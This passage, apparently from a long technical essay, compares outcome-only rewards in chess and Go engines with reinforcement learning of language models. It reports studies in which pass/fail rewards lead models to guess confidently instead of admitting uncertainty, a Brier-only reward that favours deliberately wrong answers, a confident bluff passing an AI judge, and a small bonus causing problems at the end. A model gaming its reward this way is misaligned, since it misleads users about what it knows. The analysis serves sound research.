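| Move | Q | Plies left after the move | M | Q + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.990 | 79 | +0.003 | 0.993 |
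| Quick | 0.985 | 70 | +0.030 | 1.015 |

The slow move looks slightly better without M, but adding M gives the quick move more of the search, so Leela will probably play it. Leela would favor the slow move again if the quick one's value fell below 0.963. At that value, the quick move would turn about 2.7% more wins into draws.

M therefore plays roughly the same role in chess as KataGo's score utility does in Go. Both give a winning engine something to improve, and both make it accept a small risk. But KataGo counts points in every position, while Leela factors in the length of the game only when the result looks nearly settled.

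The developers introduced the feature cautiously. Version 0.25 also made Leela prefer shorter mates once it had proved them, which carries no risk. Version 0.26 came with a network that could predict game length, but NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1* shows that the threshold was 1.0. Since Q can't exceed 1, the adjustment did nothing unless users changed the setting. Version 0.28 changed the defaults in 2021, and version 0.30 raised the threshold from 0 to 0.8.

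### Did it help?

Users and developers reported less shuffling, but none published measurements. Karlson Pfannschmidt, who had helped train one of the first networks with the new output, recommended settings that favored the quickest win. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, he told users they would most likely see "much less shuffling in won positions." Brian Richardson wrote in the 2021 thread *Lc0 Game Length* that the output didn't appear to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its trolling in endings.

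A contributor to the discussion Smith started was more cautious and said the project lacked the experiments to tell whether the output had helped. A simple test would be to play the same network with the cap at 0.03 and at zero, then compare the results and the length of the won games. Measuring the effect on training as well would require a second network, as it would for KataGo's score utility.

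Leela Chess Zero's team used the adjustment in the TCEC final in 2021, with a cap of 0.1, more than three times the current default. Leela lost to Stockfish by 19 wins to 7, with 74 draws. This result doesn't show whether the higher cap helped, because Leela didn't play the same match without it.

Leela still has the feature. Version 0.32.1, from 2025, fixed an error in how the software calculated the prediction on some systems (NewReleases, *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*). In April 2026, the developers were still preparing the next release and considering adding more outputs to the network (Jung, 2026, *Lc0 Status Update*).

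### Should an engine count material instead?

Smith wanted to go further and give Leela a utility function like KataGo's. He suggested valuing a win slightly more if the winner had more pieces left or won sooner. A mate on move 20 would then be worth more than one on move 197.

Another member, Deep Blender, objected that material in chess isn't the equivalent of territory in Go. Territory decides who wins in Go, so having more of it never hurts. In chess, a player with more pieces can still lose, and a good attack often requires giving some up. An engine that earned a bonus for leftover pieces might avoid the sacrifice that wins fastest. Deep Blender thought rewarding speed was more promising, as long as it didn't reduce the chance of winning.

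Smith also looked for a chess equivalent of changing the komi. He suggested giving the losing side more time on the clock when its opponent gets far ahead in a training game, so that it has a real chance again and the network can still learn from the remaining moves. SAI restores the balance in Go by replaying lopsided positions with a new komi. Extra time is less precise because nobody knows how many minutes make up for a lost rook. Nobody in the discussion tested any of these ideas.

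### Endgame tablebases

Chess engines can have the same problem even when they don't have to estimate who is winning. Programmers have solved every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the solutions in databases called endgame tablebases. An engine can still fail to win a won position if its tablebase records only whether each position is a win, draw or loss.

With a king and rook against a lone king, the stronger side can force mate within 16 moves from any won position. An endgame table that lists only wins, draws and losses marks nearly every safe move as winning, including a rook move to the next square and the move back. An engine that picks any winning move could move the rook back and forth until the 50-move rule made the game a draw, and a table that ignores the rule would count every position along the way as won.

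To avoid this, many tablebases also store a distance:

| The table stores | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result | Shows which moves keep the win | Can't tell progress from shuffling |
| Distance to mate | Shows the shortest route to checkmate | The route may break the 50-move rule |
| Distance to the next capture or pawn move | Shows how to reset the 50-move count in time | The route to mate may be longer and may waste material |

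The distance to mate is the number of plies until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. If the distance is 31 plies, at least one move reduces it to 30, and every reply then leaves it at 29 or less. A winner who always chooses such a move gets closer to mate each turn. In a few long endings, however, the shortest route includes more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw that a longer route may avoid.

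Measuring the distance to the next capture or pawn move solves that problem. A game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves, so a player who keeps reaching the next one without giving up the win must eventually deliver mate. But this measure can also lead an engine to play oddly. With a queen and a pawn against a knight, for example, the engine might trade its queen for the knight if the pawn alone is enough to win, because the capture counts as immediate progress.

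Leela has an option that restricts its choice to winning moves with the shortest distance of this second kind. The option is off by default, and the documentation describes the resulting play as faster but not necessarily optimal. Stockfish instead includes in its score the distance to a won tablebase position. Since version 16, it has displayed a tablebase win as 200 pawns minus 0.01 for every ply needed to reach it, so a score of 199.50 means it can force a won tablebase position in 25 moves. Faster routes score higher, so Stockfish favors them.

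Tablebases can show whether an engine like Leela throws away wins. Haque and colleagues tested Leela 0.27 on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, each with at least one move that would change the result. With a strong network and 400 search trials per move, Leela made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions, all with four pieces.

At that rate, 100 unnecessary moves would spoil about one game in 290. This estimate is rough, because endings with more pieces are harder and the positions in a real game aren't a random sample from the tables. Still, it suggests that Leela can shuffle for a long time in simple endings without throwing away the win.

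Haque and colleagues counted a move as correct if it preserved the result, even if it delayed the win. An engine that moved its rook back and forth forever would get a perfect score on their test. They left open how often Leela preserves a win but moves further from mate, and how often this would bring it close to a draw under the 50-move rule.

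## How should an engine play when it starts far behind a weaker opponent?

In a handicap game, the player who is far behind on the board can still be the favorite. A professional who gives an amateur five stones starts about 60 points behind, but expects the amateur to lose at least that many through mistakes. The professional therefore doesn't need desperate moves, and can usually win by playing soundly, keeping the game difficult and waiting for those mistakes.

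An engine that learned from games against equally strong opponents doesn't allow for the mistakes a weaker opponent will make, so its estimated win rate is saturated near zero from the first move.

A score utility gives the engine a reason not to waste points, but it still judges each move by what would happen against an equal. Suppose White has given several stones and can either settle a corner or leave it unsettled. The margins below are made up, with standard deviations after the ± sign, and the win rates follow from the bell-curve formula:

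| Move | Margin against an equal | Win rate | Margin against a weaker player | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the corner | −40 ± 10 points | 0.003% | −25 ± 12 points | 1.9% |
| Leave it unsettled | −43 ± 14 points | 0.1% | −10 ± 20 points | 31% |

If an engine counts only wins and treats its opponent as an equal, settling the corner and leaving it unsettled both look hopeless. KataGo's score utility, with its weight at 0.4, favors settling the corner by about 1.4 percentage points of win rate. But against the weaker player, leaving the corner unsettled wins more than 15 times as often. To find that move, the engine needs an estimate of how this opponent will play.

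### KataGo's games between unequal players

In January 2020, Wu described a new kind of training for handicap games in the forum thread *KataGo new run* (lightvector, 2020). In a small share of KataGo's self-play games, one side ran up to eight times as many playouts per move as the other but started at a disadvantage, from either handicap stones or an unfavorable komi. A new input to the network showed which side had the larger search.

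Wu explained that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would predict, especially in messy positions. The network therefore learns to suggest aggressive moves for the stronger side and solid moves for the weaker side. Each side then trains against the other's new style, so the stronger side needs complications that work even when its opponent is trying to simplify.

The same network plays both sides, which should discourage narrow tricks. If the stronger side keeps winning with one trap, the weaker side learns to avoid it. General ways of using a deeper search should keep working for longer.

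In a real handicap game, KataGo sets the new input to "stronger" for its own moves and "weaker" for its opponent's, which changes the network's predictions without reducing the search for the opponent's moves. Wu described this as a change of goal, from finding positions that would be good if two equal players finished the game to finding positions that would be good if a strong player finished it against a weak one. The weaker side still plays as well as it can.

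The new version played handicap games very differently. Earlier versions began by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges, which quickly decides who gets the corner. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games, though it still often played the move in even ones. Wu guessed that the invasion settles too much too early and makes the game easy for a weaker opponent.

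He also posted a game in which KataGo gave Black seven stones. One forum member, iopq, thought Black made no horrible blunders but slowly lost points through inefficient moves. Another, sorin, replied that Black's moves 106 and 108 were blunders. Either way, Black made mistakes without White having to gamble on one big trick.

### The playout-doubling setting

Users control this behavior with the playoutDoublingAdvantage setting, which runs from −3 to 3. A value of 1 makes KataGo play as though it searched twice as much as its opponent, and a value of 3 as though it searched eight times as much. Negative values make it play as though it were the weaker side.

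By default, KataGo sets the value from the handicap or komi. The limit is 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead, according to *gtp_example.cfg*. A 20-point lead allows 0.9 doublings, or nearly twice the search, and a 40-point lead allows 1.8, or about 3.5 times. The limit reaches three doublings at about 67 points, or roughly five handicap stones. KataGo has no other information about its opponent, but the handicap is a sensible clue to the opponent's strength, since players normally choose it to make the game even.

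The January 2020 release notes for KataGo 1.3 describe the resulting play as much more aggressive, perhaps even overplaying a little. In March 2020, Wu added the reverse adjustment, a negative value that makes KataGo play more solidly when it receives handicap stones. In the release notes, under *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, he called the scaling "probably still far from optimal" and suggested tuning it to the particular opponent and time limit. The automatic adjustment is off during game analysis because it would bias the win rates and scores.

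According to the settings file, the adjustment greatly improves KataGo's strength in handicap games, but neither the file nor the release notes give a figure. It is also unclear how well the method works against human opponents. Wu says that KataGo with a small search still plays at a high amateur level or better. Its mistakes come from searching too little, while human players also have habits and blind spots that KataGo never encounters in self-play.

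### Contempt in Leela

In chess handicap games, called odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela's developers first approached these games with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. They measure contempt in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 200-point advantage predicts a score of about 76%.

Leela's network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Since version 0.30, its software can adjust those chances for a difference in strength, using a setting called contempt. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) explains the adjustment and suggests a contempt of 250 for games at knight odds. In November 2023, the team put a bot called LeelaKnightOdds on the chess server Lichess with a contempt of 500 and ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for its opponent (Leela Chess Zero,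 *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023).

This changed which moves Leela preferred. Sadler observed that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often had to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece. According to an article on Lichess, Leela also avoids exchanging pieces, even when this objectively worsens its position. With fewer pieces on the board, the opponent has fewer ways to go wrong.

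Contempt worked well in fast games. In about three months, the bot won 178 and drew 2 of its games at one minute per player plus one second per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. But contempt changes only the evaluations, not the policy, so the network still outputs the same candidate moves as it would against an equal opponent. The developers advised searching at least 10,000 positions to compensate.

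Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the engine's play deteriorated quickly as it started with more pieces missing, especially bishops. The network evaluated positions as if the bishops were still there and didn't account for the pawn weaknesses their absence created. This probably reflects the shortage of training on decided positions, since ordinary self-play games don't start with missing bishops.

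An engine that treats a strong opponent as weak also plays worse. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who tunes Leela's odds bots, discussed this in the forum thread *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman, 2023) when people tried Stockfish against the new bot. He wrote that Leela with "gigantic Contempt" couldn't be expected to match Stockfish from a roughly balanced position.

### Networks trained to give odds

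During 2024, contributors to the project began training separate networks for odds games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, called them much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. The training works as follows:

1. The contributors start from an existing strong Leela network, because starting from scratch would take millions of games.
2. One side, a Leela network, plays without a piece. The other is a network such as Maia, which learned to imitate human players.
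3. The two sides never swap colors, so the new network learns to give odds with one color and to play like a human with the other.
4. The contributors train the new network on 100,000 to 500,000 of these games.

A contributor who posts as lucario6607 explained the purpose of the third step. When the search considers the opponent's replies, the network predicts human moves, so Leela can look for moves that humans are likely to answer badly. In KataGo, by contrast, the weaker side is KataGo itself with less search.

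Even with these networks, too much search made Leela worse at giving odds. According to Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, the more Leela searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent, until it plays as if the opponent were far stronger than they are.

Joshi's solution is to stop the imaginary opponent from improving as the search continues. The search works normally on Leela's turns. On the opponent's turns, it works normally until the position has had a fixed number of visits, then records how it divided those visits among the replies. From then on, it picks replies at random in the same proportions. If a blunder received 30% of the early visits, it receives about 30% of later visits too, however bad it turns out to be.

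Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search gave worse results with 20,000 positions than with 800, but search with frozen replies kept improving as it examined more positions. The bots began using frozen replies in late February 2025 and gained about 150 Elo against humans online, according to Joshi.

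The method deliberately keeps bad replies in its average, which Kierulf blamed for AlphaGo's pointless threats. In the earlier example, the threat looked attractive because 3% of the search went to replies that ignored it. That figure is wrong for an opponent who always answers, but if the opponent really does ignore the threat 3% of the time, the engine should play it.

Freezing the replies too early also causes blunders, so the bots now split their computation between an ordinary search and one with frozen replies. Lucario6607 wrote that the search still eventually finds the refutations of its own tricks and stops trying them.

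Kaufman defended this way of choosing moves in the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Brunetti, 2024). Alex Brunetti had asked about a lost position in which Black could either give up a rook or move the king and allow a forced checkmate. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook because the king move could lose at once. Kaufman replied that White would certainly take the rook, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate. He preferred the king move's 1% chance of saving the game to a 0.001% chance from giving up the rook. The king move is desperate in that it works only if White errs, but by Kaufman's estimate it is the right choice.

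### Results against masters and grandmasters

The table lists the main matches. A time of 3+2 means three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, and a draw counts as half a point for each side.

| Date | Opponent | Odds | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mixed, mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Fall 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mixed, mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
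| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. The first two knight-odds matches offer the best comparison between contempt and the specialized networks, because the two opponents had almost identical ratings. Navara faced an ordinary network with contempt, and Liang faced a network trained to give odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also gives separate results at 3+2, where Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. The difference is about 430 Elo, but it comes from only 16 games.

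The result against Lenderman was also far better than earlier engines had managed. Komodo Dragon, a traditional engine, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the Lenderman match as unofficial.

More time helps the human. Benjamin, a former US champion with a lower rating than Liang, had an hour per game and won his match narrowly. Kaufman reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, and Leela then scored one win and four draws. With so few games, the improvement may be due to chance. Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played his nine games within a day of that match and managed only one draw.

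Nakamura also had White in eight of his 14 games at rook odds, which added to his advantage. He still lost, and was surprised that the larger handicap hadn't made more difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Restrepo, 2025). He had lost 14–2 at knight odds and had drawn a match at queen odds in even faster games.

The Jerusalem event is a stricter test than most online games, because it offered prize money and ruled out cheating. The players ranged from strong club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in fast games at the same odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Kaufman estimates that a fair opponent in a slow game would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

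He also used Stockfish to measure how accurately the Jerusalem players had moved. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela won through complicated tactics, while the players who beat it simplified into a winning endgame. KataGo's two sides learned much the same two strategies from unequal self-play.

Xiong's match was part of a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters, international masters and one other strong player played more than 400 games at 3+1, and that only Xiong came out ahead. Leela often aimed for blocked positions where the opponent couldn't make progress without giving material back. Its losses took more than 70 moves on average.

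The challenge also showed that an engine can miss chances to win by overestimating its opponent. Leela readily accepted a draw by repetition while it was still far behind. Kaufman had noticed this in Jerusalem and explained that Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. A draw is a good result against such a player, but against a weaker one Leela could have played on and probably won.

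### Separating the two effects

Leela's results show that an engine can play well from far behind without a score utility or a bonus for material. Joshi's experiment is the strongest evidence because its two searches differ only in how they treat the opponent's replies.

The matches against Navara and Liang provide less clear evidence on this point. A network trained on odds games learns how humans err, but it is also trained on positions with a missing piece. Ordinary networks misjudged such positions, so exposure to them alone could explain part of the improvement. KataGo's unequal games have the same complication because they combine a weaker opponent with an unusual start.

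The evidence for valuing points comes from Go. KataGo was already popular for handicap games in 2019, before Wu introduced unequal self-play, and Jane Street credited that popularity to its use of the score. Dynamic komi and SAI's shifted target also helped in some handicap games without modeling a weaker player. An engine that is far behind therefore seems to benefit from anything that lets it tell good moves from bad ones. But the 2019 version of KataGo still invaded all four corners. KataGo needed unequal self-play to change that, and it kept the score utility.

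KataGo's users could measure the two effects separately, because they can switch off the score utility and the playout-doubling setting independently. They could run the same network with both settings on, both off, and each on alone, giving the same human-like opponent a five-stone handicap each time. The score utility should help most when the playout-doubling setting is off. When that setting is on, the opponent's expected mistakes already lift the engine's win rate away from zero, so the engine has less need of points to tell its moves apart.

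## What does the case show about rewarding only outcomes?

AlphaGo learned from an outcome-only reward, a training signal that depends only on the final result. Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in much the same way. The model answers a math problem, an automatic checker compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes answers that pass more likely. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still describes this pass/fail reward as a standard choice.

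The slack and desperate moves of Go engines suggest four lessons about rewarding only outcomes. Each lesson is partly right, and experiments on language models help show where it holds.

### A saturated reward leaves behavior undetermined

When AlphaGo was certain to win, it gave up points that students and spectators cared about, although keeping them would not have lowered its chance of winning. A system can lose something people value, even when that value doesn't conflict with its goal, simply because the reward no longer depends on it.

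When several moves give almost the same chance of winning, the system's earlier training can still determine which one it plays. AlphaGo probably settled near-ties by playing the move its policy network rated most likely, and that network was first trained to imitate strong human players. If earlier training gave a system good habits, a reward that barely distinguishes between its options may do little harm, though it also does nothing to preserve those habits.

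Saturation also occurs in language-model training. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system, built mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, with the same reward as AlphaGo: +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model answers each problem several times and learns by comparing its answers. Each answer receives a number called its advantage:

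advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times, the group size in this system, and 4 answers are correct. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

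This happens often. If the model's chance of solving a problem is p and the group size is G, the chance of a group with identical rewards is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With 16 answers, this is about 1 in 33,000 for a problem the model solves half the time, but 85% for one it solves 99% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 math problems, using the success rates of the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each:

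| Answers per problem | Problems that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

For 11.2% of the problems, the model had succeeded either every time or never, so by this estimate it would learn nothing from them at any group size. The success rates in the estimate are fixed, but in real training they change as the model improves.

The team behind *DAPO* discarded these groups and kept sampling until every problem in the batch had both correct and wrong answers. When the team added this filter, the model's score on a 2024 high-school math competition rose from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes, so its effect might have been different in another order. Later papers are less enthusiastic:

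- *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model with a 10% success rate needs about 10 attempts, on average, to produce both a correct and a wrong answer.
- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) finds that the filter adds computation without guaranteeing better results.
- *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that on hard problems it pushes the model away from wrong answers more than toward the rare correct ones.

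A group of identical rewards is much like a set of Go playouts that all end in a win, and the filter does roughly what SAI does when it changes the komi to make a lopsided position even. But unlike a developer, who can drop a problem that the model always solves, an engine has to choose a move in whatever position it faces. Dropping a solved problem also does no harm if only the final answer matters.

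The reasoning behind an answer usually matters too. But if only four of sixteen correct answers have valid reasoning, all sixteen still get the same reward. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) measured this on a set of hard logic problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format and zero otherwise.

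| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46.0% | 91.3% |
| Sound reasoning, as judged by a GPT model | 9.0% | 22.0% |

If every sound solution also had a correct answer, the share of problems that the model got right through flawed reasoning rose from 37% to 69%. Training improved the reasoning, but much less than it improved the answers.

A correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is the nearest equivalent of slack play, but it may be luck, whereas a half-point win in Go is still a complete win. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) gives the possibility of lucky answers as a reason to reward the whole proof instead of only the answer.

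### A threshold fixes an attitude to risk

An engine that receives the same reward for every win plays safe when ahead and gambles when behind. This behavior follows from the reward, so DeepMind didn't have to choose it separately.

Indifference to the margin of victory or defeat is also right for a tournament. Anyone who rewards only wins has accepted that indifference, knowingly or not. This matters most when the reward's cutoff between success and failure isn't the one people care about.

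Tests for language models often have this problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students taking an exam. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero. A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best choice. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine graded this way.

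An AI rewarded only for correct answers has an incentive to guess when it is unsure, just as a losing Go engine has an incentive to gamble. A failed invasion in Go harms nobody, but a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can do more damage than no answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

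Results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher if only correct answers count, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 and the newer model −4. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show how their training rewards affected them.

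Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide a more direct test. They trained the same models on factual questions with different rewards:

| Model | Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1 correct, 0 "I don't know," −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
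| Qwen2.5-7B | No extra training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1 correct, 0 "I don't know," −1 wrong | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

As the theory predicts, the pass/fail reward eliminated "I don't know" in both models. Qwen made more errors than before, but Llama made fewer, because it had rarely declined to answer to begin with and it learned to answer more questions correctly.

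The one-point penalty made both models too cautious, and they ended up with fewer correct answers than they had without training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to groups, common early in training, that contain only wrong answers and "I don't know." In such a group, declining always scores above average, and there is no correct answer to score higher. Their method therefore penalizes "I don't know" whenever at least one answer in the group is correct. It brought Llama to 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong.

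Developers can adjust how much risk a model takes through its rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

But the training method can override the setting. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how this happens when a model has come to decline almost every question:

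1. The developer sets a penalty of 4.5 points, so that the model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure.
2. In a group of eight, the model declines seven times and gives one wrong answer.
3. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is itself proportional to the penalty. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, exactly what it would get with a penalty of 1.
4. A single correct answer would get +2.65. The two cancel out at a 50% chance of being correct, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

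Nobody chose the 50% threshold, which makes this a better example of the lesson than Go. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and in tests that trained only a small decision layer on top of a frozen model. No one has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when the whole model is trained.

### Did the engine do what its designers asked?

The engine pursued the goal its designers gave it, so any fault lies in how they specified that goal. The usual reply is that they wanted it to win and it did, so there was no fault.

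Rewarding only wins suits tournament play, where AlphaGo's half-point victory over Ke Jie was a complete success. The same reward is a poor specification for an engine that teaches students, so whether the specification was at fault depends on what the engine is for.

AlphaGo's worst moves in its loss to Lee Sedol lowered its own chance of winning, so neither the lesson nor the reply applies to them. They came from errors in its search and evaluation, which we would overlook if we blamed the objective.

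For language models, it is harder to argue that the pass/fail reward was the true goal. OpenAI notes that, under its guidelines, it is better for a model to express uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. Yet most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined reward a confident guess over an expression of uncertainty.

Even a sensible specification can produce behavior that it doesn't call for. Che and colleagues found this when they trained a whole model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty for errors. They gave it a mixture of questions it could usually answer and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The best response would have been to keep answering the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

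The model stopped answering both the easy and the hard questions. On 500 easy questions it hadn't trained on, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. It still knew the answers, since it got 94–97% right when the researchers forced it to respond. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had evidently taught it to decline questions in general.

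Saturation then kept it from recovering. If p is the model's probability of answering, the push from the reward is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × average gain from answering

The same product, p × (1 − p), determines how much an extra point changes the win rate in SAI's curve. By step 8,000, p had fallen to about 0.00002, making the push about 12,500 times weaker than at p = 0.5. Training of this kind often also pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull weakens by the same factor.

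A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, although this was a single run. Che and colleagues built the question mixture to meet the conditions of their theory, and they point out that other teams have used a one-point penalty without this failure. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common it is.

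Language models also add a source of error that Go lacks. The rules of Go determine the winner, so an engine can't get credit for a win without winning. When one language model grades another, a confident bluff may pass as correct, as Kalai and colleagues note. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* describes rewarding whole proofs as closer to the real goal, but more resource-intensive and more vulnerable to the judge's quirks. Its training system replaces malformed or highly repetitive responses with a fallback answer before the judge scores them.

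### When does a finer reward help?

A more detailed reward helps only if it is bounded and too small to outweigh the main goal. The early Monte Carlo programs averaged scores, so a large winning margin could outweigh a better chance of winning. KataGo limits its score utility so that even the least valuable win, at 0.6, is worth more than the best loss, at −0.6.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a similar condition for language models. They had a model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and rewarded both:

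reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, called the Brier score, is smallest on average when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being correct. A model whose stated confidence closely matches that chance is called calibrated.

The correctness term is essential. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. It could give that answer with 30% confidence, or give an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence:

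| Reward | Best answer | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | +0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |

A model rewarded only by the Brier score does better by being wrong on purpose. Adding a reward for correctness removes that incentive. The logarithmic score is another standard measure of calibration, but its penalty has no upper limit, and here it outweighs the reward for being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the Brier score with the correctness reward always favors the answer most likely to be correct, and that a similar reward exists for any bounded score of this kind.

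Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
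| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The finer reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In training on math problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy, but accuracy on other subjects was slightly lower, at 50.9% instead of 52.5%.

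Like KataGo's score utility, the Brier score distinguishes results that the main reward treats as equal. But a finished Go game has an exact score, while we can't tell from a single answer whether 70% was the right level of confidence. Language models are also regularly asked questions unlike those in their training, just as an engine in a handicap game plays a different opponent from the one it trained against. The correctness-only reward made calibration on these unfamiliar questions worse.

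Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. With equal weights, a calibrated answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p². Raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.0101, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003, so the model gets little reward for improving on its hardest questions. They doubled the weight of correctness in their own runs, and both accuracy and calibration improved.

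A small, bounded bonus can still cause serious problems. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points. The models could also earn a bonus for predicting what they would observe next, totaling at most 0.1 points per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

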